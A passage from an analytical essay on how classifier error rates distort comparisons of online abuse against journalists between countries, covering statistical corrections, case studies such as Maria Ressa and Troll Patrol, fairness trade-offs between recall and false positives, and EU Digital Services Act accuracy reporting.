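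Such a test would require much less labelling than HateDay. Finding 80 hateful tweets at Kenya's prevalence would mean labelling about 52,000 random tweets, while finding 80 attacks at the six-country rate would mean labelling about 640 replies. Researchers could reduce the labelling further by sampling a larger share of high-scoring replies and weighting the results to correct for it, as long as every reply has some chance of selection. In the audit's engagement-weighted samples, tweets without early engagement had no chance of selection, so two-thirds of the hateful tweets were missing and weighting could not correct for this. A sample that left out low-scoring replies would likewise leave out the attacks that the classifier misses.

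## Comparing levels of abuse between countries with an imperfect classifier

Researchers often use a classifier to estimate what share of the replies to a journalist are abusive, then compare that share between people or countries. The result depends on both the amount of abuse and the classifier's errors. If the classifier detects a larger share of the abuse in one country than in another, the first country will seem more hostile to journalists even if the true levels are equal.

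### From the true rate to the measured rate

A classifier flags the abusive replies that it catches and the harmless replies that it mistakes for abuse. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of replies that it flags is

measured rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In the next table, a tenth of replies are abusive in both countries and only recall differs.

| | Country A | Country B |
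|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 3% |
| Abusive replies caught, as a share of all replies | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Harmless replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Measured rate | 10.7% | 7.7% |

Abuse seems 39% more common in country A than in country B. Even if the true rate in A were only 8%, the measured rate would be 9.2%, and A would still rank above B.

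False positives can distort the comparison more than missed abuse does, because most replies are harmless. At a prevalence of 10%, one extra percentage point on the false positive rate raises the measured rate of abuse by 0.9 points, while one extra point of recall raises it by only 0.1. If country B's false positive rate were 6.3%, its measured rate would also be 10.7%, and the two countries would look equal even though the classifier misses half of the abuse in country B.

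Comparisons over time within one country are safer. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the measured rate changes by (*r* − *f*) times the change in true prevalence, so the measured change is smaller than the true one but in the same direction. A new slogan that the classifier doesn't recognise would break that assumption.

### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true prevalence:

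*p* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. For country A, it gives (0.107 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 10%. For country B, it gives (0.077 − 0.03) ÷ (0.50 − 0.03), which is also 10%.

The correction works only with error rates from the country in question. If researchers measured recall in country A and used that figure for both, they would estimate B's prevalence at 6.1%. The apparent gap between the countries would be wider than before the correction.

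Measuring the error rates requires labelled replies from each country, and those labels also allow a second method. Researchers can check what share of the flagged replies are abusive (the precision) and what share of the unflagged ones are, then weight the two:

*p* = measured rate × precision + (1 − measured rate) × share of unflagged replies that are abusive

The next table compares the margins of error for 800 randomly chosen, independent replies per country, assuming the classifier has also sorted a very large number of unlabelled replies.

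| Method | 95% margin, recall 80% | 95% margin, recall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 800 labels and ignore the classifier | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Correct with recall and the false positive rate | ±1.8 points | ±3.3 points |
| Correct with precision and the share of abuse among unflagged replies | ±1.4 points | ±1.8 points |

When the classifier has poor recall, the standard correction is less precise than counting the labels. The second method is better in both cases, but its figures depend on how common abuse is. Researchers therefore cannot reuse them for another country or for a month with much more abuse.

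### Carole Cadwalladr, Maria Ressa and Rana Ayyub

The International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) and computer scientists at the University of Sheffield used the same language tools to study abuse of journalists in Britain and the Philippines. In *Carole Cadwalladr*, Posetti, Maynard and colleagues analysed nearly 2.1 million English tweets sent to the British reporter who exposed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The software identified 10,400 of them (0.50%) as clearly abusive. For ICFJ's *Maria Ressa* (2021), the researchers extracted 1,128 highly explicit tweets (0.28%) from 399,131 sent to the head of Rappler.

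This doesn't show that a larger share of the tweets to Cadwalladr were abusive. The tools work mainly on English and on mixtures of English and Tagalog, so they miss much of the abuse in Tagalog. If recall was 50% for Cadwalladr and false positives were negligible, a recall of 29% for Ressa would explain the whole gap. The categories "clearly abusive" and "highly explicit" may also differ.

ICFJ describes its counts as severe underestimates and puts recall at around 50% for abuse in English, based on earlier studies by the Sheffield scientists. The paper it links to concerns politicians in the 2019 British general election, so recall may differ for English abuse of a Philippine journalist. Neither study gives a false positive rate. Because the measured rates of abuse are so low, even a small false positive rate could account for much of the count. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless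 tweet in a thousand, about 400 of the 1,128 flagged tweets to Ressa would be errors.

Comments on Ressa's Facebook page show more clearly how much a search for explicit abuse misses. The researchers grouped 9,433 comments in several languages by topic, and 54% fell into clusters of attacks. A search for highly explicit abuse in English found only 263 comments, or 2.8%. The attacks also look different depending on which method is used.

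| Type of attack | Share of comments in the attack clusters | Share of the 263 explicit English comments |
|---|---|---|
| On her professional credibility | 46% | 45% |
| Personal | 26% | 50% |
| Accusing her of political bias | 28% | 5% |

Political accusations almost disappear from the explicit sample. Many of them use "dilawan", from the Tagalog word for yellow, to accuse her of siding with the opposition. The researchers chose the smaller sample for its explicit language, so the drop is not strictly a classifier error. But a comparison of the Philippines with Britain based on explicit English abuse would leave out much of the political hostility in the Philippines.

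The tools are more useful for finding sudden increases in abuse. The largest peak on Twitter followed an interview with Australia's ABC in May 2020, and the third largest followed Ressa's conviction for "cyberlibel" that June. The order of the peaks is uncertain because the English-language interview may have drawn more abuse in English, which the software detects best, but the peaks also appeared in the Facebook data.

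The software could not capture some of the most serious abuse. In February 2021, a Twitter user sent Ressa a death threat that relied on text inside an image, with no abusive words in the message itself. It was still online two weeks after the study's lead author reported it. The analysis also excluded private messages on Facebook Messenger, where Ressa said she had received the worst abuse.

The same team studied Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whom Hindu nationalists have targeted for being a Muslim woman. *Guidelines for monitoring online violence against female journalists* (Posetti, Maynard and Shabbir, 2023) describes how attackers impersonated her on Twitter and put her likeness in a fake pornographic video. A text classifier might catch replies that mention the video, but not the video itself. The researchers also found "presstitute" in abuse aimed at Ayyub, Ressa, two South African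 journalists and the Lebanese presenter Ghada Oueiss. Adding that word to a detection tool could improve recall in several countries, while "dilawan" would help only in the Philippines.

### Footballers, MPs and journalists in Britain

In *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024) of the Alan Turing Institute analysed 45.5 million English tweets to 4,602 British public figures. They used separately trained models for different groups, including some models from their earlier DoDo project. They reported precision and recall for each group, which is enough information to correct the measured levels of abuse for the classifiers' errors.

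Both *p* × recall and measured rate × precision give the share of tweets that are abusive and flagged. The true rate is therefore

*p* = measured rate × precision ÷ recall

The last column of the next table applies this formula. Precision depends on prevalence, so the calculation assumes that abuse was about as common in the test tweets as in the full data.

| Group | F1 | Precision | Recall | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
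|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male MPs | 0.68 | 71% | 65% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Female MPs | 0.61 | 67% | 56% | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Male journalists | 0.62 | 61% | 64% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Female journalists | 0.66 | 66% | 66% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Male footballers | 0.65 | 65% | 64% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Female footballers | 0.62 | 79% | 51% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

After the correction, MPs still receive the largest share of abuse, followed by journalists and then footballers. An F1 of 0.62 is good enough for differences this large, but not for the difference between male and female journalists, which shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.2. If each test set had 3,000 tweets and about 7% were abusive, each corrected rate for journalists would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way.

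Error rates borrowed from another group can also distort an estimate. The classifiers for male footballers and male journalists had the same recall, 64%, but their precision and measured rates imply false positive rates of about 0.9% and 3.1%. An analyst who used the footballers' error rates to correct the journalists' figure would estimate an abuse rate of 10.2% instead of 7.0%. These groups share a country and a language, so error rates from another country could be even less suitable.

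The claim in the paper's title comes from a regression model that adjusts for followers, activity and the number of tweets each person received. In this model, journalists receive abuse at 11.7 times the rate of footballers, and MPs at 5.5 times, so the rate for journalists is about 2.1 times the rate for MPs. Correcting for classifier errors lowers that ratio to about 1.8 or 1.9, so the ranking again stays the same.

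The comparison between journalists and MPs does not hold up because of how the model adjusts for time. Burke-Moore and colleagues collected tweets to journalists for 26 weeks and tweets to MPs for 61. The model adjusts for the total number of tweets each person received over the whole period, and then again for the length of the period. Suppose a journalist and an MP each receive 10,000 tweets, 700 of them abusive, but the journalist receives them in 26 weeks and the MP in 61. The share of abuse is the same, but the adjustment for time makes the journalist's rate 2.3 times as high in the model.

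Everyone in a profession has the same adjustment for time, so removing it divides the ratio of 2.1 by 2.3. This gives 0.92, which puts journalists slightly below MPs. The calculation assumes that the paper describes its model accurately. If it does, the ranking in the title depends far more on the time adjustment than on the classifiers' errors.

The later journal version of *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* compares political parties. After adjustment, Labour MPs received abuse at a rate 36.4% lower than Conservative MPs, whose party was in government at the time. Annotators had disagreed more often about tweets on the border between criticism and abuse, so the classifier may have mistaken some angry criticism of the government for abuse. But its errors would have to be very unequal to explain the whole gap. For example, if 10% of the tweets sent to each party's MPs were abusive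 and the classifier caught 65% of those, its false positive rate would have to be about 1% for Labour and 5.7% for the Conservatives.

### Crowd, experts and machine in Troll Patrol

A correction also depends on whose labels researchers treat as correct. Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* (2018) estimated that 7.1% of 2017 tweets mentioning 778 women politicians and journalists in the UK and US were "problematic" or "abusive". More than 6,500 volunteers labelled 288,000 tweets, and three experts labelled a smaller set.

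Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*, compared an earlier set of labels from volunteers with the experts' labels and tested several classifiers. The experts agreed with one another more (kappa 0.54) than the volunteers did (kappa 0.26). The table shows how closely three sets of decisions matched the experts' majority vote, counting problematic tweets as abusive.

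| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for the project (BERT) | 50% | 44% | 0.47 |
| Volunteers' majority vote | 41% | 53% | 0.46 |
| Perspective | 29% | 52% | 0.38 |

The model and the volunteers matched the experts about equally well. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1 on these same labels, which makes the software look better than it is. Judging from the volunteers' figures, they labelled about 29% more tweets as abusive than the experts did. If volunteers had labelled the tweets from one country and experts those from another, the first country would have appeared to have more abuse even if the levels were the same.

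Amnesty International writes that its model had "about a 50% accuracy level" because it flagged two in every 14 tweets, while the experts flagged one. Comparing totals cannot establish accuracy, since the model and the experts may have flagged different tweets. If half of the model's flags were correct and it flagged twice as many tweets as the experts, it would have found all of the abuse. Delisle and colleagues report a recall of only 44%, so the two accounts may describe different versions or thresholds of the model.

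Amnesty found that women at right-leaning news organisations received 64% more problematic and abusive mentions than women at left-leaning ones. This gap could partly reflect country instead of politics, because Amnesty's main results pool the two countries and more of the women at right-leaning organisations worked for British papers. In Delisle and colleagues' list of journalists, 132 of the 148 women at the *Daily Mail*, *The Sun* and Breitbart worked for the two British papers, compared with 124 of the 402 at *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* who worked for *The Guardian*. The list has more names than the final analysis, so the exact proportions may differ.

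The direction was reversed for politicians, with women in left-leaning parties receiving 23% more problematic and abusive mentions. The later result for Labour and Conservative MPs was the opposite of this, although that study covered both sexes, one country and different years.

Amnesty's sample also left out tweets that Twitter or their authors had deleted before Amnesty collected it in March 2018. If Twitter removes abuse more quickly in one language than in another, tweets in the second language will seem more abusive in any historical sample, even with a perfect classifier.

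### Why published rates do not form a ranking

It would be easy to put the published rates for different countries in one table and read it as a ranking.

| Study | Recipients | What the researchers counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Women journalists at British and American outlets | Problematic or abusive tweets | 7.0% |
| Burke-Moore and colleagues | British women journalists | Tweets that threaten, insult, derogate, mock or belittle | 6.8% |
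| Peña-Fernández and colleagues | Spanish journalists and outlets | Harassment or hate | 2.4% |
| Posetti and colleagues | Carole Cadwalladr, UK | Clearly abusive tweets | 0.5% |
| ICFJ | Maria Ressa, Philippines | Highly explicit tweets | 0.3% |

The British figures alone differ by a factor of 14. Cadwalladr was the target of a sustained campaign, yet her measured rate is far below the average for British women journalists in the Turing data, most likely because the team that measured her rate counted only clear abuse, while the Turing team also counted mockery and belittling.

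The Spanish figure needs a different correction. If the manual checks by Peña-Fernández and colleagues removed all the false positives but did not cover the unflagged replies, the measured rate is *p* × *r*. The true rate would then be 3.0% if recall was 80% and 4.8% if it was 50%. Translation into English may also have lowered recall for Spanish political insults. These figures therefore don't show that Spanish journalists receive less abuse than British ones.

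### What monitoring projects check

Posetti and colleagues drew on nine case studies, covering about 18 million posts, to write their 2023 guidelines for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They warn that automated tools have inherent biases and limited accuracy, and they want people to remain involved in the analysis. They also recommend reporting the percentage of replies that are abusive as well as the number, which makes it easier to compare journalists with different audiences. However, their list of useful statistics does not include recall or a false positive rate.

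Under the guidelines, technology companies should report on abuse of women journalists in every language and region where they operate. But the template for recording incidents has no field for the language of a message. Adding one would let an organisation check whether its software had missed a larger share of the recorded threats in Hindi than in English. Such records would not be a random sample of all abuse, but they could reveal a serious weakness in the software.

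The Sheffield and ICFJ researchers have also been developing an early warning system for attacks on women journalists. ICFJ describes work on cases from India, Lebanon, Malta, Mexico and South Africa, and plans for open-source tools. *Monitoring Online Abuse*, from the University of Sheffield's Centre for Freedom of the Media, describes a dashboard intended to predict when online abuse may lead to offline violence. Neither source gives error rates by language or country, and no current monitoring project appears to have published them.

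*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the newest global study, uses a survey. This avoids classifier errors and can cover private messages, but respondents in different countries may define abuse differently.

If recall differs between countries, an early warning system with the same alert threshold everywhere will need a larger attack to trigger it in some countries than in others. Suppose the system sends an alert when it detects 100 abusive replies in an hour. Ignoring false positives, a journalist would have to receive 125 abusive replies in that hour to trigger an alert where recall is 80%, but 200 where recall is 50%. To set comparable thresholds, the developers would need labelled replies from each country and language, including replies that the system did not flag.

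## When errors fall unevenly: fairness to journalists and to those who reply

When a classifier misses an attack, the journalist is harmed because she reads the insult or overlooks a threat among hundreds of ordinary replies. Flagging a harmless reply mainly harms the reader who wrote it, because fewer people see the criticism. A classifier can therefore be equally fair to journalists in two countries but not to their readers, or the reverse. How much each error matters depends on what happens to a flagged reply.

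### A filter that the journalist controls

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PressProtect*, designed a filter for Twitter after interviewing eight Asian American and Pacific Islander journalists. They asked the journalists to sort ten abusive tweets into three groups: those they would want to see as usual, those they would move to a separate folder and those they would never want to see. Seven would remove sexually explicit language aimed at a journalist, and six put at least one hostile tweet in the separate folder. Two wanted to see even rude comments if they dealt with the story. Three hesitated to block people or hide replies because others can see this and may accuse them of censorship.

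PressProtect therefore scores each reply for toxicity and relevance. It counts a reply as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5, and as relevant if GPT-3.5 rates its relevance to the journalist's article at 3 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | At the top of the first page | Lower on the first page |
| Toxic | Behind a button | Behind the button and a further switch |

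The filter deletes nothing, and people who reply cannot tell how it sorted their replies. A false alarm keeps a reply off the journalist's first page, but everyone else can still read it.

The relevance score is the weaker part of the design. On 300 labelled replies, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 75%, so it missed a quarter of the relevant ones. Its F1 was 0.80. The published figures imply that at least two-thirds of the replies were relevant, so a program that labelled every reply relevant would have had about the same F1 or a higher one.

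Eight journalists, two of them from the first group, then tried the filter on old replies for 20 to 45 minutes. Five accepted its mistakes in exchange for the protection. "I'm not really worried about missing good comments," said one, who already received more messages than anyone could answer. Missed threats worried them more. Five wanted the software to pick out urgent physical threats, which Perspective's toxicity score does not separate from insults. One participant, who often speaks at public events, would stop using the filter to see everything.

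Han and colleagues did not measure how much abuse the filter missed, and they did not compare countries. They also never deployed it, because Twitter made access to its data too expensive weeks after they began building it in February 2023.

### Removal by a platform

A false alarm does more harm when the platform deletes a reply, because nobody can then read it. Platforms initiate most of these decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) says that in the second half of 2025 Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, compared with about 155,000 that followed notices of illegal content from users and organisations without special status. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms, found that the platforms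 enforced the vast majority automatically and uniformly across the European Economic Area. So if software misreads a Polish idiom, the reply will usually disappear in Spain and Finland too.

Appeals are a poor measure of who suffers the errors. Independent bodies in the EU overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That rate can't be applied to all removals, because people mostly contest the decisions they consider unjust. Groups also differ in how likely they are to appeal, as Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. A group could have more of its harmless replies removed than another and still win fewer appeals.

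### Evidence of a campaign

A press-freedom organisation that uses a classifier to document a harassment campaign needs it to miss few attacks and raise few false alarms. Missed attacks weaken the journalist's complaint. False alarms can wrongly label critics as harassers, and a government that wants to dismiss the report will look for them. If the organisation publishes 5,000 flagged replies and the classifier's precision is 70%, 1,500 of those replies are not harassment.

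Staff can check every flagged reply before publication, which removes most false alarms but doesn't recover the attacks that the software missed. In a country where recall is poor, the finished report will be accurate but incomplete. This matters most for journalists without influential employers. One participant in the PressProtect study repeatedly reported state-sponsored accounts without success, and had to ask the newsroom's security team to contact Twitter staff directly. Without a security team to do this, a freelancer in Lahore may have only the documented record to rely on.

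### Readers who write in a dialect

False alarms can affect some readers more than others, for example when annotators mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults. Garg and colleagues list four widely used datasets in which researchers have found racial bias, and some of this research concerns African-American English. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that dialect differences may bias Perspective's scores.

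A comparison by journalist can miss this bias completely. Suppose that two journalists each receive a tenth of their harmless replies in a dialect, and that a classifier wrongly flags 20% of those but only 3% of the rest. The false positive rate is then 4.7% for both journalists:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%

The journalists receive equal treatment, yet a reader who writes in the dialect is nearly seven times as likely to have a harmless reply flagged. To find such a gap, researchers have to calculate the false positive rate by the writer's dialect as well as by the journalist's country.

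The same applies to writers' politics, about which much less is known. Garg and colleagues wrote in their 2022 survey that research on bias by political affiliation was not yet popular. A simple test would be to score pairs of sentences such as "You are a mouthpiece for the government" and "You are a mouthpiece for the opposition". A large difference in scores would suggest that the classifier is more likely to flag criticism of one side as harassment.

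### Three definitions of equal treatment

Researchers have turned the idea of fairness between groups into several precise conditions. For two countries, the three most relevant are:

- **Equal recall:** the classifier catches the same share of abusive replies in both countries.
- **Equalised odds:** recall and the false positive rate are both the same.
- **Equal precision:** the same share of flagged replies is abusive in both countries.

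*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome. In its main example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to.

How to apply equal opportunity to harassment is less obvious because a filter affects two sets of people. The favourable outcome for journalists is that the filter hides an attack, so equal opportunity means equal recall. For readers, the favourable outcome is that a harmless reply stays visible, so it means equal false positive rates, and equalised odds satisfies both conditions.

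### Why the conditions conflict

Equalised odds and equal precision cannot both hold if abuse is more common in one country than in the other, unless the classifier makes no false alarms or catches nothing. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, demonstrates the conflict with a rearranged form of the formula for precision. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

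*f* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × *r*

If recall and precision are the same in both countries, a difference in *p* forces a difference in *f*. For a recall of 80% and a precision of 70%, the false positive rate must be 4.9% where 12.6% of replies are abusive:

0.126 ÷ 0.874 × 0.30 ÷ 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.049

Where 2% are abusive, it must be 0.7%. The next table shows what happens when developers hold any two of the three measures equal.

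| Held equal | 12.6% of replies abusive | 2% of replies abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 80%, precision 70% | False positive rate 4.9% | False positive rate 0.7% |
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 4.9% | Precision 70% | Precision 25% |
| False positive rate 0.7%, precision 70% | Recall 11% | Recall 80% |

In the first row, harmless replies to the more heavily attacked journalist are seven times as likely to be flagged. In the last row, readers are treated equally and the flags are equally reliable, but the journalist who receives the most abuse has almost no protection.

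Chouldechova's proof came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

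Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the replies scored 0.3 should be abusive in each country. The second is that abusive replies should have the same average score in both countries, and the third is that harmless replies should too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or abuse is equally common in both countries.

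A short calculation shows why. Let *y* be the average score of abusive replies and *x* the average score of harmless ones. With calibrated scores, a country's overall average score equals its prevalence, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which gives

*x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *y* is 0.6, *x* must be 0.058 where prevalence is 12.6% and 0.008 where it is 2%. The same *x* and *y* fit both countries only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning the classifier never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that no score can come close to meeting all three conditions unless prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal.

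Some of the difference in prevalence, and so some of the conflict, may come from stricter annotators in one country.

### Which errors should be equal?

There is a good case for equal recall in a filter that only the journalist sees, because readers have no right to her attention and many journalists cannot leave social media without harming their careers. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equal opportunity is a useful condition when missed cases are a greater worry than false alarms. Missed attacks may also drive people out of public life. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that women in visible public roles, including journalists, face more sexualised attacks, which aim to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part.

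Equal recall doesn't mean equal exposure, however. If a filter has a recall of 80%, a journalist who receives 1,260 attacks sees 252 of them, while one who receives 200 sees 40. To reduce the first journalist's exposure to 40, the filter would need a recall of 97%. Equal recall also doesn't guarantee that a filter catches the worst messages. If 20 of the 1,260 attacks are death threats, the filter could miss all 20 and still have a recall of 80%.

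When a platform removes replies, the people who wrote them have a stronger claim to fairness than the journalists do. Davy associates recall with users' safety and precision with freedom of expression. Precision is useful for judging a platform's decisions as a whole, but someone who criticizes a journalist has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that a harmless reply is removed. In the first row of the table, precision is 70% in both countries, but the false positive rate is 4.9% in one and 0.7% in the other.

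The harm from unequal error rates also depends on the penalty. Chouldechova shows that the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the gap in their error rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the mild penalty. If each flag brought a seven-day suspension, the average suspension for a harmless reply would be 8.2 hours at a false positive rate of 4.9% and 1.2 hours at 0.7%. If a flag only moves the reply to a second page, the same gap in error rates does little harm.

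Developers can also weigh errors by their severity. Suppose that missing an abusive reply costs *m* and flagging a harmless one costs *h*. If a reply has probability *q* of being abusive, flagging it is the better choice when *qm* is greater than (1 − *q*)*h*, that is, when

*q* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

If missing abuse is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is a 50% probability that it is abusive. If missing a death threat is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for threats falls to about 2%. A newsroom could therefore send every possible threat to its security team while hiding only the clearest insults. This fits what the PressProtect participants wanted better than any single toxicity score does.

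It is hard to agree on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Chouldechova cites criminal justice estimates that put the cost of a missed reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm, which correspond to thresholds of 28% and 6%. The method also needs scores that are true probabilities in each country, which Perspective's scores are not.

### Journalists who work for the state

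So far, we have treated the journalist as the vulnerable party, but a presenter on state television may have far more power than the people who reply to her. If she denies that police shot protesters and a viewer answers, "You lie for murderers," the annotation rules of the six-country study would label the viewer an "attacker" because the reply is toxic.

Hiding the reply does little harm if the presenter uses a private filter. If a platform removes it, the public can no longer read a criticism of the government there. If the broadcaster adds it to a count of attacks on its staff, officials could use the count to justify measures against their critics. A classifier with equal recall and equal false positive rates would not prevent these harms, because the annotators labelled the reply as abuse.

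Excluding state journalists from protection would be a crude solution. They receive death threats and sexual abuse too, and some publicly funded broadcasters are independent of the government. Someone would also have to decide which outlets count as state media, and governments would want to influence that decision.

A better approach is to label what a reply does. Threats, sexual insults and the publication of private addresses can count as abuse whoever the target is, while accusations about a journalist's work get a separate label. The same rule has to apply to state and independent journalists. If "propagandist" is criticism when viewers say it of a state presenter, then "lifafa", the Pakistani term for a bribed journalist, may also be criticism when a reader says it of an independent reporter. Thousands of identical accusations from coordinated accounts can still be harassment, but the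 evidence for that is the coordination more than the wording.

Telling annotators who wrote a reply and whom it addresses might help them recognise political criticism, but Garg and colleagues warn that such background information can also trigger annotators' prejudices. Nobody appears to have tested a harassment classifier separately on replies to state-media journalists, and the outlets Wang and colleagues name are all Western.

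### Separate thresholds for each country

If a single threshold gives unequal recall across countries, developers can set a different one for each. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this without retraining the classifier, which makes the method attractive to a newsroom that uses someone else's software. No platform appears to have published country-specific thresholds for harassment.

The method works best when scores in one country are all too low by the same amount. If a classifier scores every Hinglish reply 0.2 lower than an equivalent English one, lowering the Hinglish threshold by 0.2 corrects this. The method works less well when the classifier is worse at telling abusive replies from harmless ones in that country. The next table assumes that a tenth of replies are abusive and that the scores of abusive and harmless replies follow normal curves of equal width.

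| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Country B, same threshold | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Country B, lower threshold | 80% | 21% | 30% |

With the lower threshold, the classifier detects the same share of harassment against journalists in both countries, but harmless replies from readers are now four times as likely to be flagged in country B as in country A.

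Developers could instead achieve equalised odds by making country A's filter worse, using partly random decisions to lower its recall to 50%. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds shifts the burden of poor classification to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve it. This makes sense for a bank that loses money on bad loans. But a worse harassment filter would expose journalists in country A to more abuse without reducing the amount that journalists in country B read, and the platform might lose nothing.

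Separate thresholds also require labelled replies from every country. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 5 points, researchers would need to label about 1,950 random replies in a country where 12.6% are abusive, and about 12,300 where 2% are. They would have to repeat this work as insults change.

Another objection to separate thresholds is that they treat identical replies differently. A reply with a score of 0.6 might stay visible under a Kenyan journalist's post but be hidden under a British journalist's. The objection is strongest when scores are calibrated, because both replies then have the same chance of being abusive. When scores are not calibrated, 0.6 may mean a 60% chance of abuse in one country and 30% in the other, so it is the single threshold that can hide one reply and leave up another that is just as likely to be abusive.

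A journalist can set the threshold of a private filter herself, as five PressProtect participants wanted. That avoids most of the objection, since she is only deciding what to read first. But if the software distinguishes abuse poorly in her language, any setting that catches most of it will also hide many harmless replies.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation in each official EU language. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), and these platforms must report twice a year.

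Davy calls the accuracy indicators published under the law so far "essentially meaningless" and argues that the law should have required precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues report that the new templates include both, but that compliance was poor. Of the eight platforms they examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper describes LinkedIn's figures as broken down by language in one place and by country in another.

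The overall figures are also hard to compare. If accuracy, precision and recall describe the same decisions, they imply what share of the tested posts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The last column of the next table uses this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
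| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Less than 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, but its recall is 52%, so its software missed almost half of the content that broke the rules. TikTok's recall is much higher, but its figures make sense only if nearly all the tested posts broke the rules. It may have tested mainly posts that its software had already flagged, in which case its recall is a poor measure of what the software missed. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same decisions, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would make its accuracy at least 89%, which is more than it reported. The templates standardise the names of the measures but do not ensure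 that platforms calculate them on similar samples.

Even consistent figures would not show whether classifiers work equally well for journalists from different countries. They cover every kind of prohibited content, including spam and nudity, and do not show recall for harassment. A figure for German would combine Germany and Austria, and the law does not require figures for Urdu or Hindi. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request platforms' internal data. They could ask for random samples of replies to journalists in several EU countries, including replies the software did not flag, and measure both kinds of error themselves.
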